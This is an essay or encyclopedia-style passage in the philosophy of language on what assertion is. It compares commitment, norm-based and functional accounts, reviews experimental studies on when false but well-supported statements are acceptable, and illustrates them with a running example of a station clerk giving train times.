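Speakers can also limit their commitment in advance by saying "I think it's 23:40". Milić (2015), in *Asserting as Commitment to Knowing*, observes that someone who only guessed can dismiss the question "How do you know?" by replying that he never said he knew. The clerk can't reply this way, because he said "23:40" without qualification. Milić concludes that to assert something is to commit oneself to knowing it. He also points out that when an assertion turns out to be faulty, the speaker typically takes it back or admits that he didn't know. Other philosophers hold that the speaker vouches only for the truth of the assertion, or for having good reasons to believe it.

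Michael Rescorla defends a more lenient view, on which no norm governs the making of assertions. Norms apply only afterwards, when someone challenges the speaker and he must either defend his claim or retract it. A clerk who invented "23:40" would break no rule of assertion until somebody asked him how he knew. This seems too lenient, since most travellers never ask.

### Geurts's case for commitments

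The philosopher of language Bart Geurts argued in 2019 that all communication, not just assertion, is a matter of sharing commitments. Harris (2019), in *Intention and commitment in speech acts*, sets out Geurts's definition of commitment before criticising it. A commitment relates a speaker, a hearer and a proposition. The speaker must act consistently with the proposition's being true. The hearer is entitled to act on the proposition, and if it turns out to be false, she may hold the speaker responsible for the consequences of her doing so. For example, if the traveller stays in town for dinner because the clerk answered "23:40", and then finds the station dark, she can hold him responsible for stranding her.

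Geurts distinguishes speech acts by whether the speaker is committed to the proposition as a goal. If the clerk promises to hold the train, he must treat holding it as a goal, whereas if he says it leaves at 23:40, he must act as if this is already settled.

In *Normative evolutionary pragmatics*, Geurts holds that speakers' commitments don't depend on what they have in mind. In one example, Fred promises Wilma to do the dishes. She can infer that he intends to do them, but the promise also makes him responsible for doing them, and that responsibility, unlike the intention, isn't a psychological state. Geurts even allows that people can have commitments about propositions that have never occurred to them.

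Geurts has several objections to theories that explain speech acts by intentions. One is that they require young children to attribute mental states to other people before they can communicate, and he thinks nobody has a working model of how children could learn to do this. Another is that they don't cover institutional acts. A judge who finds a defendant guilty must act accordingly, whatever is going on in the judge's mind. A third is that they can't explain talking to oneself. Geurts can explain it more easily because he counts a person's beliefs and intentions as commitments to herself. The woman who writes that she no longer loves her husband and then burns the page would be making a commitment only to herself.

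Harris replies that we can't yet explain how children acquire most of their concepts, so intentionalists have no special problem here. He concedes that the evidence looked bad for intentionalists until the early 2000s, because children under four could talk quite well but consistently failed spoken tests of whether they understood other people's minds. Researchers then developed nonverbal tests and found signs of this understanding in toddlers and even infants. One popular explanation is that young children can attribute mental states, but spoken tests are too demanding for them to show it.

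This may not settle the matter. In *Commitment sharing as crucial step toward a developmentally plausible speech act theory?*, Rakoczy and Behne (2019) note that many researchers had come to think the puzzle about young children was solved, but warn that it may be returning in full force. Even if Geurts is right about children, adults like the clerk might still rely on intentions that children lack.

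Harris has a better answer to the point about institutions. Two sufficiently deluded people could commit themselves to acting as if they were married, but this wouldn't make them married. People become married through a legal or social procedure, which Geurts's simple relation between two people and a proposition leaves out.

### Harris's defence of intentions

Harris doubts that a commitment can have any effect if nobody knows about it. He imagines a speaker and a hearer who share a delusion about what the speaker has committed himself to. Suppose the clerk says "23:40", but he and the traveller both become convinced that he said "22:40". As Harris reads Geurts, the clerk could still be committed to 23:40. But the traveller will arrive in time for a 22:40 train, and the clerk will defend 22:40 if she challenges him, so his real commitment makes no difference to what either of them does.

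A commitment can exist while nobody has it in mind, as a forgotten clause in a lease does. But the clause starts to matter only when a lawyer finds it, which supports Harris's point. Speakers who want their commitments to guide what people do have to care what hearers believe about those commitments. As with Searle's account, though, this belief is about what the clerk has vouched for, whereas Grice required a belief about the train.

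Harris also objects that Geurts makes the hearer's acceptance part of the speech act. Suppose the clerk predicts that he will be at the window until midnight, and the traveller takes this as a promise to wait for her. Harris wants to say that the clerk made a prediction and the traveller misunderstood it, but on Geurts's account it's hard to say that he made a prediction. Geurts could reply that the clerk only attempted a prediction, but on his account such an attempt comes from an intention, which he takes to be a commitment to oneself with a goal. Harris concludes that this reply comes very close to intentionalism.

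Another of Harris's arguments concerns backup plans. We can tell someone to arrive on time and then add that if she is late, she should come in quietly by the back door. But it is odd to say that the seventh decimal place of some number is 7 and then add that if it isn't 7, it's 8. Harris's explanation is that a speaker giving an order is trying to produce an intention, and it makes sense to have a second plan in case the first fails, while a speaker making an assertion is trying to produce a belief, and it doesn't make sense to believe that the digit is 7 and keep 8 as a backup.

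A commitment theorist can explain this differently: someone who vouches for a digit shouldn't sound ready to abandon it before anyone has challenged him. Harris himself observes that promises behave like assertions here, since it is odd to promise a paper by the 20th and then add that otherwise it will come on the 21st. That fits the commitment explanation, because someone who promises also answers for the result. However, Geurts thinks that people who give orders take on commitments too, so he would still have to explain why those commitments allow a backup plan.

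Harris accepts that assertions create commitments, but he thinks intentions can explain them. He borrows from Michael Bratman's theory of how people act together. Suppose two people are baking a cake, and each intends their plans to fit together. If one tells the other to cream the butter while secretly planning to do it himself, he undermines their shared plan and deserves a rebuke. Harris thinks exchanging information is a joint project of the same kind. The clerk and the traveller both intend that she learn something about the train and that neither be misled. If the clerk tells her a time he doesn't believe, his intention that she believe it conflicts with that project. If he was only pretending to cooperate, he has wronged her by pretending.

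This explains the clerk's commitment well, but not the spokesman's. The spokesman and the reporter aren't working together to find out whether the minister saw the memo, and he isn't fooling the reporter into thinking they are, yet the reporter can still hold him to his denial. Harris could look for a broader aim they share, such as keeping the briefings civil. But that aim doesn't require the spokesman to tell the truth about the memo, so it's hard to see how it would commit him to what he says.

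### Committing oneself by accident

People can commit themselves without meaning to. Green's example is someone who accidentally clicks a "pay now" button. He may have committed himself to paying, but he hasn't promised to pay. Green thinks assertions, like promises, can't be made inadvertently. A sleepwalker who utters "It's raining outside" hasn't asserted anything.

Now suppose the clerk means to say "22:40" but says "23:40" by mistake. He never intended to vouch for 23:40, but he is answerable for it until he corrects himself. He did intend to answer the traveller. If he had been reading a line from a novel aloud to himself when she asked, he could say in his defence that he wasn't talking to her. If he then watched her leave with the wrong idea and said nothing, she could blame him for his silence, but not for telling her something false.

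A speaker can take on a commitment without intending the hearer to recognise it. Suppose a trainee at the ticket window thinks that nobody can hold trainees to their answers. He answers the traveller's question with "23:40", expecting her to understand him. He doesn't intend her to recognise that he has taken on a commitment, because he wrongly thinks he hasn't. If he is wrong about the train, "I'm only a trainee" might lessen the blame, but he would still have told her something false.

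The trainee is a problem for Searle, who required the speaker to intend the hearer to recognise his undertaking. He is also a problem for Alston, if taking on liability knowingly means realising that one has taken it on. Green's weaker requirement, that the speaker act openly and intentionally, fits the trainee better.

The commitment may also depend on the hearer. Harris agrees with Geurts that someone who speaks too quietly for anyone to notice hasn't committed himself to anything. This makes it awkward to define assertion as commitment to a hearer. When Bill announced that the station was closed, not realising that Lisa had left the room, he seems to have asserted it, but nobody was there to hold him to it.

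### Whether commitment is enough

Peirce thought that assertion involved both a commitment and an effort to convince the hearer. As the Encyclopedia reconstructs his view, the speaker tries to convince her by giving her evidence that he believes what he says, and in doing so he becomes accountable for its truth. Later commitment theorists could keep the accountability and drop the effort. The example of the spokesman suggests that they should, since he is accountable for a denial that he doesn't expect to convince anyone. But they would then lose Peirce's explanation of why speakers make themselves accountable.

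Peter Pagin argues that committing oneself to a proposition isn't enough to assert it. Suppose the clerk replies, "I hereby commit myself to the truth of the proposition that the last train leaves at 23:40." He has committed himself, but Pagin thinks he hasn't asserted that the train leaves then. At most he has declared that he intends to be committed, and that declaration could be accurate even if the last train left at 23:10.

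MacFarlane, like Manuel García-Carpintero, replies by separating what a speaker says from what he asserts. The clerk says that he commits himself, and by saying so he asserts that the train leaves at 23:40. Swearing seems to work the same way. Searle and Daniel Vanderveken noted that if a woman swears that she is a certified forklift operator, we can report that she claimed to be one. Yet it could be true that she swore it even if she has never driven a forklift. Likewise, the clerk's declaration could be accurate even if the train doesn't leave at 23:40, but that doesn't show that he asserted nothing about the train. If the traveller missed it, she could fairly say that he had told her the wrong time, even though he phrased his answer as a commitment.

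But an insurer could also use Pagin's sentence to agree to pay for the traveller's hotel if the train doesn't leave at 23:40. He would have to pay if it didn't, yet he wouldn't be claiming anything about trains. This is a problem for an account of assertion that requires only a penalty for being wrong. It is less of a problem for Alston, because the traveller can't reproach the insurer for a late train, or for Brandom, because she can't ask him how he knows when it leaves.

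Neri Marsili and Mitchell Green reply that Pagin's test is unreliable because it depends on questionable assumptions. The Encyclopedia points out that similar sentences are also a problem for rival theories. If the clerk says, "I hereby represent myself as believing that the last train leaves at 23:40", he doesn't seem to assert that it leaves then. So even if Pagin is right, his argument gives no reason to return to defining assertion by what the speaker wants the hearer to think.

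Marsili and Green concede that assertions are more than their social effects. Alston had already required that the sentence also present the proposition explicitly. Cull combines this requirement with Brandom's duty to defend and thinks the result can answer Pagin. Pagin's sentence, taken as a whole, presents a proposition about the speaker, so on this definition it isn't an assertion about the train. But "I swear that the last train leaves at 23:40", taken as a whole, is also about the speaker, and we would normally say that someone who swore this had asserted that the last train leaves at 23:40.

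### Why anyone would want the commitment

Commitment accounts don't require a speaker to intend the hearer to believe him, but they leave open why anyone would want his commitment. Sometimes people want the commitment itself and don't have to believe the person who makes it. An employee who thinks her manager's instruction is a mistake may ask him to confirm it by email, so that she can show later whose decision it was. The reporter may want the spokesman's denial on record because he expects to prove it false.

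The traveller is in a different position, because a right to complain won't get her home. Defenders of the assurance view point out that being answerable may make the clerk more careful, but his care helps her only if she relies on the time he gives her, and normally she will do that because she believes it. Geurts answers that commitments help people coordinate their actions. If she were meeting the clerk for a drink, his commitment to a time might be all she needed, since it would help to bring him there. But she is trying to catch a train, and the clerk's commitment doesn't affect when it leaves.

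## Assertion as an act governed by a norm

Some philosophers define assertion by a rule about when a speaker may assert something. A clerk who has no idea when the last train leaves breaks this rule if he says "23:40". Even if the clerk is willing to take the blame for being wrong, the traveller could object that he shouldn't have said it.

### One rule for every assertion

Timothy Williamson gave such rules a common form: one must assert *p* only if *p* has the property C. Philosophers disagree about what C is, and four proposals dominate the debate.

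- *Knowledge:* the speaker knows that *p*.
- *Truth:* *p* is true.
- *Justification:* the speaker has good enough reason to believe *p*.
- *Belief:* the speaker believes *p*.

Williamson defends the knowledge rule. Suppose the clerk answers "23:40" because he read it in a misprinted timetable, and the last train leaves at 23:10. He obeys the belief and justification rules but breaks the truth and knowledge rules. If he invents "23:40" without believing it, and it happens to be right, he obeys only the truth rule.

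None of the four rules mentions the traveller. Whether the clerk obeys them depends on the train, his beliefs and his reasons, not on whether she believes him or whether he wants her to. These accounts can therefore accommodate the speakers who posed a problem for Grice. If the spokesman knows that the minister saw the memo, he breaks all four rules each time he denies it, but each denial is still an assertion.

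Like Searle, Williamson thinks that the rule is constitutive, meaning that it defines assertion. A rule against rudeness can't define assertion, because it also applies to questions and gestures. The rule of assertion applies only to assertions, and simply because they are assertions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the resulting definition: a speaker asserts *p* if and only if, in saying it, he is subject to the rule. He can be subject to the rule without obeying it, just as a footballer who picks up the ball commits a foul because the rule against handling applies to him. The rule doesn't apply to a spectator who picks up the ball, so he commits no foul. In the same way, the ignorant clerk breaks the rule of assertion, but an actor who speaks the same line on stage can't break it.

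An assertion can obey this rule and still be wrong for another reason, as when someone reveals a secret he knows to be true. A lie that saves a life breaks the rule but may be the right thing to say.

The definition doesn't explain what makes an utterance subject to the rule. It would be circular to say that the rule applies to the clerk's "23:40" because he is asserting it. Alston answered that the speaker subjects himself to the rule. But a follower of Grice could say that the clerk becomes subject to it by trying to get the traveller to believe him, and the norm account would then depend on the intention it seemed to replace.

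### The case for knowledge

Defenders of the knowledge rule appeal mainly to three patterns in conversation. One is that it sounds odd to say, "The last train leaves at 23:40, but I don't know that it does." Both halves could be true at once. But a speaker who obeyed the knowledge rule would have to know both, and if he knew the first half, the second would be false.

Another pattern concerns lotteries. Suppose someone tells the traveller, "Your ticket didn't win", only because a million people bought tickets and there was one prize. He is almost certainly right, yet it seems wrong to say this flatly before he has heard the result. Making the lottery larger doesn't help, which suggests that high probability isn't enough to justify the assertion. The third pattern, which Milić relied on, is that hearers can ordinarily ask "How do you know?"

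The philosopher John Turri, in *The test of truth* (2013), adds two observations about questions. The traveller can ask, "Do you know when the last train leaves?" and expect the same reply as if she had asked when it leaves. And the clerk can reply, "Sorry, I don't know", although she asked about the train, not him. Turri explains this by saying that only someone who knows the answer has the standing to give it.

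Other rules may also explain these patterns. When a traveller asks the clerk how he knows, the clerk can give a satisfactory answer by offering good reasons, without proving that he has knowledge. Hearers also ask "Are you sure?", which by the same reasoning would show that speakers must be certain. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, we may not need a special rule. Perhaps speakers represent themselves as knowing what they assert, and the person who talks about the lottery ticket does wrong because misleading people is wrong.

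The knowledge rule also seems too strict about honest mistakes. A friend asks whether you have any pets, and you say that you have a cat at home. Unknown to you, burglars have just stolen the cat. Your answer seems proper, but it breaks both the knowledge rule and the truth rule. Williamson replies that you would escape criticism because it was reasonable to say it. His opponents ask why reasonableness shouldn't then be the rule.

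### A teacher who doesn't believe her lesson

Jennifer Lackey objects that a speaker can properly assert something she doesn't believe. In her example, Stella, a schoolteacher and convinced creationist, recognises that the evidence for evolution is stronger but keeps her faith. She tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. Lackey calls this a selfless assertion and thinks Stella is right to make it. Since Stella doesn't believe what she says, she doesn't know it either, so her assertion breaks both the belief rule and the knowledge rule. Lackey's own rule requires only that it be reasonable for the speaker to believe what she says, whether or not she does.

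Willard-Kyle, in *Being in a Position to Know is the Norm of Assertion*, tries to keep the link with knowledge without requiring belief. On his rule, a speaker should assert only what she is in a position to know. His example is a hypochondriac who can't bring himself to believe that he doesn't have flu, although several tests and his doctor have shown that he doesn't. The man doesn't know this, but someone with a different psychology could know it in his position. Stella is in the same position on evolution. The rule still forbids asserting from the odds alone that a lottery ticket lost, because the odds don't put anyone in a position to know that it did.

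Stella fits Grice's original analysis better than his revision. She may well intend her pupils to believe what she tells them, as the first clause of the original requires. The revision requires her to intend them to think that she believes it. She needn't intend that, and a pupil who has heard about her religion may know that she doesn't believe it.

### Asking people about Maria's watch

The rules differ most clearly on false statements that the speaker has good reason to believe. Several philosophers have asked ordinary speakers about such statements. In Turri's experiments, participants read about Maria, who owns so many watches that she keeps an inventory, which she knows is extremely accurate but not perfect. A dinner guest asks whether she has a 1990 Rolex Submariner, and the inventory lists one. Some participants read that the inventory was right, and others read that it was wrong.

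In the first experiment, with 66 participants, only 3% of those who read that the inventory was right said that Maria should not tell her guest she has the watch, compared with more than 80% of those who read that it was wrong. Her evidence was the same in both cases. In another experiment, some participants first had to say whether it was reasonable for her to think she had the watch, and 68% of them still said that she shouldn't claim to have it. Turri also let people choose among seven replies. They most often chose a flat "I do have one" when the inventory was right and "I probably do have one" when it was wrong. The second reply is arguably true even if the watch isn't there.

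Nobody would blame Maria for trusting her inventory, and defenders of the justification rule take this as a sign that she would break no rule. Turri tested that inference with 65 people. Some read about Doreen, who is driving at 60 miles an hour where the limit is 55, because a mechanic has left her speedometer inaccurate and it reads 55. The others read about Robert, who tells his guests that there is a rare coin in his library just after a thief has taken it. Almost everyone said that the person they read about didn't deserve criticism. Only 49% said that Doreen's speed was incorrect in any sense, and only 46% said this of Robert's statement.

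Doreen was plainly speeding, so people sometimes deny that someone broke a rule when they mean that the person had an excuse for breaking it. Turri is right that such denials are weak evidence against a truth rule. He also infers from the similar percentages that Robert broke a rule. This inference is less convincing, because the two groups may have had different reasons for their answers, and the groups were too small to show that the true rates are close.

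Reuter and Brössel (2018), in *No Knowledge Required*, object to Turri's use of "should". People may say that Maria shouldn't claim to have the watch because she wants to tell her guest the truth and would fail, which is unrelated to any rule of assertion. Also, a rule that forbids asserting what we don't know doesn't oblige us to assert what we do know. They therefore asked some of their 213 participants whether Maria was permitted to claim to have the watch. They also suspected that mentioning the inventory's mistakes made her evidence seem weak, so they left the mistakes out of half of the stories.

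In *The norm of assertion* (2018), Kneer varied the wording with other stories. In one, June reads the time from a station clock and tells a friend on the phone that it is half past five. In another, Bob thinks his friend Jill drives an American car, as she did for years, but she has bought a German one. The table shows how many participants approved of the statement when it was false but the speaker had good evidence for it.

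| Story | "Should" say it | "Permitted" or "appropriate" to say it |
|---|---|---|
| Maria, who knows that her records can be wrong (Reuter and Brössel) | 18.5% | 76.9% |
| Maria, with no mention that she knows this (Reuter and Brössel) | 62.5% | 87.8% |
| June and the stopped clock (Kneer) | 65% | 85% |
| Bob and Jill's car (Kneer) | 65% | 90% |

Turri's result reappears in the first row, but only when the question uses "should" and the story mentions that Maria knows her records can be wrong. In the other three stories, most people approved of the false statement with either wording of the question.

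Kneer also tested a version in which June's clock has stopped but happens to show the right time. Since Edmund Gettier's work in the 1960s, most philosophers have denied that someone who is right by luck in this way has knowledge. Among participants asked the "should" question, only 38% said June knew the time, but 95% said she should tell her friend. This counts against the knowledge rule even if statements have to be true.

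Good reasons seem to matter more than truth when the two conflict. In another of Reuter and Brössel's stories, Maria forgets that she has the watch and says that it isn't in her safe, which is true only because a burglar has taken it. About a quarter of participants thought she was permitted to say this, compared with 91% when she remembered the watch and wrongly said that it was still there. Each answer option included a reason, which may have influenced some participants, but Kneer got a similar result without them. In his story, Carlos tells a woman at an airport that her flight leaves from gate 24. When he had read this on the departures monitor, 93% approved, compared with 16% when he had only a hunch. Since 85% accepted that he believed his hunch, most participants did not treat sincere belief as enough.

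Kneer (2021), in *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan*, presented the stories of Bob and Carlos to 1,091 people in their own languages. 80% of Americans, 75% of Germans and 83% of Japanese approved of Bob's false statement. At least 96% in each country approved when Carlos had read the monitor, but no more than 12% did when he had a hunch.

Marsili and Wiegmann (2021), in *Should I say that?*, found more direct evidence that "should" misleads. Most participants took a question about what someone should say to be about what it was in that person's interest to say. When the experimenters prompted the intended reading, participants overwhelmingly accepted false statements that had good support.

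Some evidence supports the other side. In *The distinctive "should" of assertability* (2017), participants judged whether someone should make a statement and rated its truth, morality, rationality, etiquette, legality and folly. Truth best predicted their judgement, but this would also happen if people thought getting things right was in a speaker's interest. *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification*, a reply to Reuter and Brössel, reports a failed replication and concludes that the standard of justification for assertions itself depends heavily on truth.

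The word "permitted" may mislead too, since people who excuse Doreen might also say that she was permitted to drive as she did. It would help to ask them whether she was. For now the results favour a rule that tolerates reasonable mistakes, mainly because Kneer found majorities for it even with the word "should". If that is the rule, the traveller can take the clerk's "23:40" as a sign that he has good grounds, but the clerk may follow the rule, be wrong, and make her miss her train.

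### How the hearer comes back

Some philosophers who sympathise with the knowledge rule think it leaves out the point of telling people things. García-Carpintero proposes that one must assert *p* only if doing so puts one's audience in a position to know that *p*. He thinks this version brings out the social function of language. It doesn't require the clerk to make the traveller believe anything, because she can be in a position to know the time and still refuse to believe it. But under this rule, whether he may answer depends on her situation as well as his own.

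García-Carpintero's rule has awkward results. Suppose the clerk knows that the last train leaves at 23:40 and sincerely says so, but the traveller has good reason to distrust him because she has caught him lying before. His answer may not put her in a position to know when the train leaves, and if it doesn't, he has broken the rule even though he told her the truth. The exam candidate who answers "1815" when asked the date of Waterloo also breaks it, since the examiner was already in a position to know the date, even though that is the answer she wants. Willard-Kyle, who has criticised the rule, avoids these results because his own rule requires only that the speaker be in a position to know.

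The hearer can also affect how good the speaker's reasons must be. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you defrost a curry that you think you cooked for a vegan dinner a month ago. You may tell a friend who mildly dislikes cheese that there is none in it, but you would need to be surer if she had a deadly allergy to lactose. Mikkel Gerken and Rachel McKinnon defend rules on which the required justification varies with context. The allergy matters because your friend will probably believe you and eat the curry. You needn't intend her to believe you, but you have to consider what will happen if she does.

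Turri found no sign that people judge Maria more harshly when more is at stake. Whether a curious neighbour, an insurance appraiser or a federal prosecutor asked about the watch, between 65% and 74% of people said she shouldn't make the false claim. But this doesn't refute Gerken and McKinnon, because Maria's statement was false and her evidence was the same in every version. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether people expect a speaker to check more carefully before answering a prosecutor.

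Hearers also matter when we ask why assertion should have a rule at all. Reuter and Brössel argue that we can't say when it is reasonable to believe what people tell us until we know when they are permitted to say it. If people were allowed to assert whatever would get a laugh, we should be very cautious about believing them. If they were allowed to assert only what they knew, we could normally take their word unless we had good reason to think they were ignoring the rule.

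Willard-Kyle describes a related coordination problem. If one clerk gives times that are only probable and another gives only times he is certain of, a traveller who can't tell them apart doesn't know how far to rely on either. A shared rule would solve this, much as a rule to drive on the right helps drivers. The rule need not be the same everywhere, and Willard-Kyle claims only that his own holds for present-day speakers of English. Nor need it be rigid. Sanford Goldberg, for example, treats knowledge as a default standard that can give way in "conditions of epistemically diminished hope".

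These explanations work only if speakers mostly follow the rule. A traveller who learns that clerks are required to know what they assert, but that the clerks at this station usually guess, has no more reason to believe them than before. The explanations also make the hearer's belief part of the reason for having the rule, even though the rule refers only to the speaker.

### Which permitted answer to give

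A rule of assertion forbids some answers, but it doesn't determine which of the permitted ones a speaker should give. The clerk knows that the last train leaves at 23:40, that it leaves before midnight, that it has four carriages, and that the railway cancelled it twice last month. The knowledge rule permits him to say any of these things or to say nothing.

Williamson could fairly reply that the rules of chess don't tell a player which legal move to make either. But they do specify what counts as winning, so we can understand why a player chooses one legal move over another. The knowledge rule specifies no such goal, so to explain why the clerk says "23:40" and not "before midnight", we have to mention the traveller's question and her need to find out when to be on the platform.

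A speaker can also use this freedom to influence what the hearer believes. Suppose the clerk wants the traveller to take a room at his brother's hotel. She asks whether the 23:40 is reliable, and he replies that the railway cancelled it twice last month. He knows this is true. He also knows that the train has run every night since, but doesn't say so. He has asserted only what he knows, and he chose it because of what it would lead her to believe.

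## How assertions can serve to produce belief without anyone intending it

Travellers ask clerks for train times because the answers have often been true and helped them catch their trains. If clerks had always named times at random, travellers would have stopped asking long ago. A rule about when clerks may give a time doesn't explain why travellers ask. Some philosophers use this kind of explanation to argue that assertions have the function of giving hearers true beliefs, meaning that people still make assertions partly because earlier ones had this effect. An assertion can have this function even if the speaker doesn't intend to produce a belief.

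### Why people go on making statements

Graham (2019), in *The Function of Assertion and Social Norms*, offers a working definition. A thing has the function of producing some effect in a system if and only if:

1. it produces that effect in the system;
2. the effect benefits the system;
3. the thing persists in the system because of that benefit.

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Pumping is its function because it keeps the animal alive, and so keeps the heart going. The noise doesn't help explain why animals still have hearts. Things can persist because of their benefits in other ways too. People learn to repeat what worked, copy what worked for others, and make new screwdrivers like the old ones that drove in screws.

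Millikan (1995) relies on this idea in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* when she discusses the grammatical form used for statements. She argues that hearers keep responding to that form with belief because, often enough, they gain useful knowledge by doing so. If statements never gave them true beliefs, hearers would stop believing statements, and speakers would lose their reason for making them. This includes liars, since a lie works only on people who still believe what they hear. Millikan therefore concludes that the function of these sentences is to produce true beliefs, not just beliefs. Graham extends her argument from the grammatical form to the act of asserting.

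"Often enough" can be much less than half the time. Millikan's example is the eyeblink reflex. It may go off uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye, but its function is still to protect the eye. So a single statement can have the function of producing belief even if it has no chance of doing so. This covers the bored announcer, the spokesman who keeps denying that the minister saw the memo, and the candidate who gives the examiner a date she already knows. The lying clerk uses a sentence against its function, as someone might use a screwdriver to jam a door.

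The philosopher C. A. J. Coady imagined Martians whose reports about absent things were always false. The Martians would find the reports false when they checked them and go wrong when they relied on them, so they would stop relying on them. Coady concluded that the Martians couldn't have a practice of reporting, and that any such practice must be reliable. Graham thinks the argument also needs the premise that speakers have no reason to expect belief from hearers who never accept reports. Even with this premise, the argument shows only that reports can't all be false, not that most are true.

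Graham also still appeals to what speakers want in his explanation. He says a central reason for making reports is to get others to believe them, and that a speaker who succeeds will try it again. His account therefore allows an individual speaker not to care about being believed, but doesn't show that the practice could survive if no speaker ever cared.

### A signalling game

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis introduced a kind of game that helps show how a practice could survive without such intentions. Suppose the last train leaves from platform 1 or platform 2, with equal probability. The clerk can see which, but the traveller can't. The clerk lights a red or a green lamp, and the traveller walks to one of the platforms. Both get 1 point if the traveller finds the train and 0 if she doesn't. The table gives each player's average points for different combinations of habits.

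| | She goes to 1 on red, 2 on green | She goes to 2 on red, 1 on green | She always goes to the same platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| He lights red for 1, green for 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| He lights green for 1, red for 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| He always lights the same lamp | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the clerk always lights the same lamp, the traveller learns nothing from it and finds the train half the time. If he lights a different lamp for each platform and she reads the lamps correctly, she always finds it, and neither can do better by changing. If she reads them backwards, she never finds it, but either of them can fix this by reversing their own habit. They can also get stuck. If he always lights red and she always goes to platform 1, she finds the train half the time, and neither can improve on that by changing alone.

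Nobody in this game has to intend anything. Two machines that tended to repeat whatever earned them points could settle into one of the habits that score 1, even though neither had any notion of the other. They would then keep using the lamps because the lamps were informative.

However, the points depend only on where the traveller walks. They would be the same if the red lamp simply caused her legs to carry her to platform 1. We can describe her as believing that the train leaves from there or as following an instruction to go there, and the game gives us no reason to prefer either description.

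Millikan discusses real signals of this sort. When a hen calls her chicks to food, the call probably leads directly to their coming, without their forming a belief about food, combining it with a desire to eat, and working out what to do. Millikan holds that the call both describes where the food is and directs the chicks to it. She calls such signals pushmi-pullyu representations, after Doctor Dolittle's two-headed animal. She considers a representation that only describes more sophisticated, because its user must combine it with a goal before acting on it.

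We have more reason to speak of belief when hearers use the same signal for different purposes. A photographer may want to take a picture of the train from the opposite platform. A lamp that just sent everyone to platform 1 would spoil his picture, but if he learns from the lamp where the train is, he can go to platform 2. Similarly, a traveller who learns from a spoken answer that her train leaves at 23:40 can have dinner, phone her sister or give up and book a hotel. The variety of things people do with assertions therefore supports the view that assertions have the function of producing belief, though the game alone doesn't establish it.

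### When the speaker would gain by lying

In the game, the clerk and the traveller want the same thing. If the clerk instead got a point whenever the traveller missed the train, he would reverse any code she followed. She would do better to ignore the lamp, and it would soon stop affecting what she did. Graham calls this the stability problem. A predator that imitates its prey's mating signal gets a meal, but if this happens often enough, the prey will come under pressure to ignore the signal.

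Even enemies' interests can coincide in a particular case. If a gazelle shows a predator that it has seen her, she can avoid a chase she would probably lose, and the gazelle doesn't have to run. Millikan thinks people's interests coincide often enough to keep statements mostly useful. For example, someone who wants a friend to collect him from the airport has no reason to lie about when he lands.

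Graham doubts that this is enough, since people often gain by deceiving each other. Hearers protect themselves by checking what they hear against what they know and by remembering who has misled them. A clerk who wants travellers to believe him tomorrow therefore has a reason to tell the truth today. Graham adds social norms, which work because people who break them feel guilty and others disapprove. With a norm against lying, a clerk who would otherwise gain by lying may do better to tell the truth. As evidence for such a norm, Graham cites how people react to lies and the fact that social scientists routinely give truth telling as an example of a social norm. He admits that how much each mechanism contributes is a difficult empirical question.

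Unlike the knowledge rule, one of his norms also requires people to share information they have when someone needs it, and another forbids misleading information as well as false information. The first would require the clerk to tell the traveller the time if he knows it. The second would forbid him to mention only last month's two cancellations in order to send her to his brother's hotel.

### Knowledge instead of true belief

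In their book *Sharing Knowledge*, Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion propose that assertion has a different function, which is to share knowledge. They hold that a good assertion is one disposed to generate knowledge in others. Greco (2023), in a review with the same title, explains their argument with the example of a coffee shop. Customers pay for espresso because they enjoy it, and their payments keep the baristas making it, so espresso has the function of giving customers a pleasant taste. Similarly, speakers produce assertions, and hearers give belief in return because they get knowledge.

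Kelp and Simion use this function to explain why we might have a knowledge rule. The clerk could consult the timetable, rely on his memory or guess, and some of these methods give travellers knowledge more reliably than others. He dislikes criticism, so a rule that exposes him to criticism for guessing gives him a motive to check. On this explanation, the rule exists to help hearers gain knowledge, even though it refers only to what the speaker knows.

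It isn't obvious that the function of assertion has to be producing knowledge. If the clerk guesses correctly, the traveller still gets home, although she would be unwise to rely on a clerk who kept guessing. Graham sets this dispute aside. It matters little to whether assertion aims at belief, since on the usual view people believe whatever they know.

Greco objects that assertions may also have an intended function, and that fulfilling it may contribute to how good they are. The clerk may mean to inform the traveller while taking part in a practice that persists because it informs people. We can explain the practice by its function without assuming that every speaker has this intention, but that doesn't show that the intention is absent or unimportant.

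### Raising the hearer's confidence

Producing true belief can't be all there is to assertion. Graham grants that animal signals share this function, and the deliberate frown and the flashing headlights seem to serve it too. On Mark Jary's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, assertion differs partly in the safeguards that apply to it. Speakers face sanctions for misleading people, and hearers can decide not to accept what a speaker says and think instead about why the speaker said it, which the hen's chicks probably can't do.

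Peter Pagin describes assertion as informative by default. On his account, the hearer normally raises her credence, or degree of confidence, in what is asserted above 0.5. He ties this response to surface features of the utterance, such as a declarative sentence and a typical intonation.

Suppose the traveller thinks that 23:00, 23:20 and 23:40 are equally likely, so her credence in each is about 0.33. If the clerk's "23:40" raises her credence in that time to 0.9, she responds in the default way. If it raises her credence only to 0.45, she doesn't respond in the default way, because she thinks 23:40 is the most likely time but still probably wrong. She also doesn't respond that way if she was already certain of the time, because her credence can't rise. The clerk makes an assertion in all three cases, because his utterance has the surface features that normally go with the default response.

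A credence just above 0.5 is weaker than what we usually call belief. If the traveller thought 23:40 was only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, she would hardly say she believed it, and she might go to the platform early. So Pagin's account makes a change in the hearer's opinion part of what assertion is, but the change can be less than full belief.

Pagin describes a pattern of behaviour, while Millikan and Graham explain why such a pattern would last. Neither account requires the clerk to think about the traveller's thoughts. He can give the time because he believes it is right, and hearing him can make her more confident.

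### Speakers who have trouble understanding belief

Grice's second clause also requires the clerk to intend that the traveller recognise that he intends her to believe something. To have this intention, he seemingly has to think about what she thinks he intends her to believe. If some people tell others things without being able to think in this way, telling doesn't require the intentions Grice describes.

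Psychologists often test whether children understand that beliefs can be false by showing them a scene with two dolls. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. Anne moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for the marble when she returns. Children under four usually choose the box, where the marble really is, although many already talk well.

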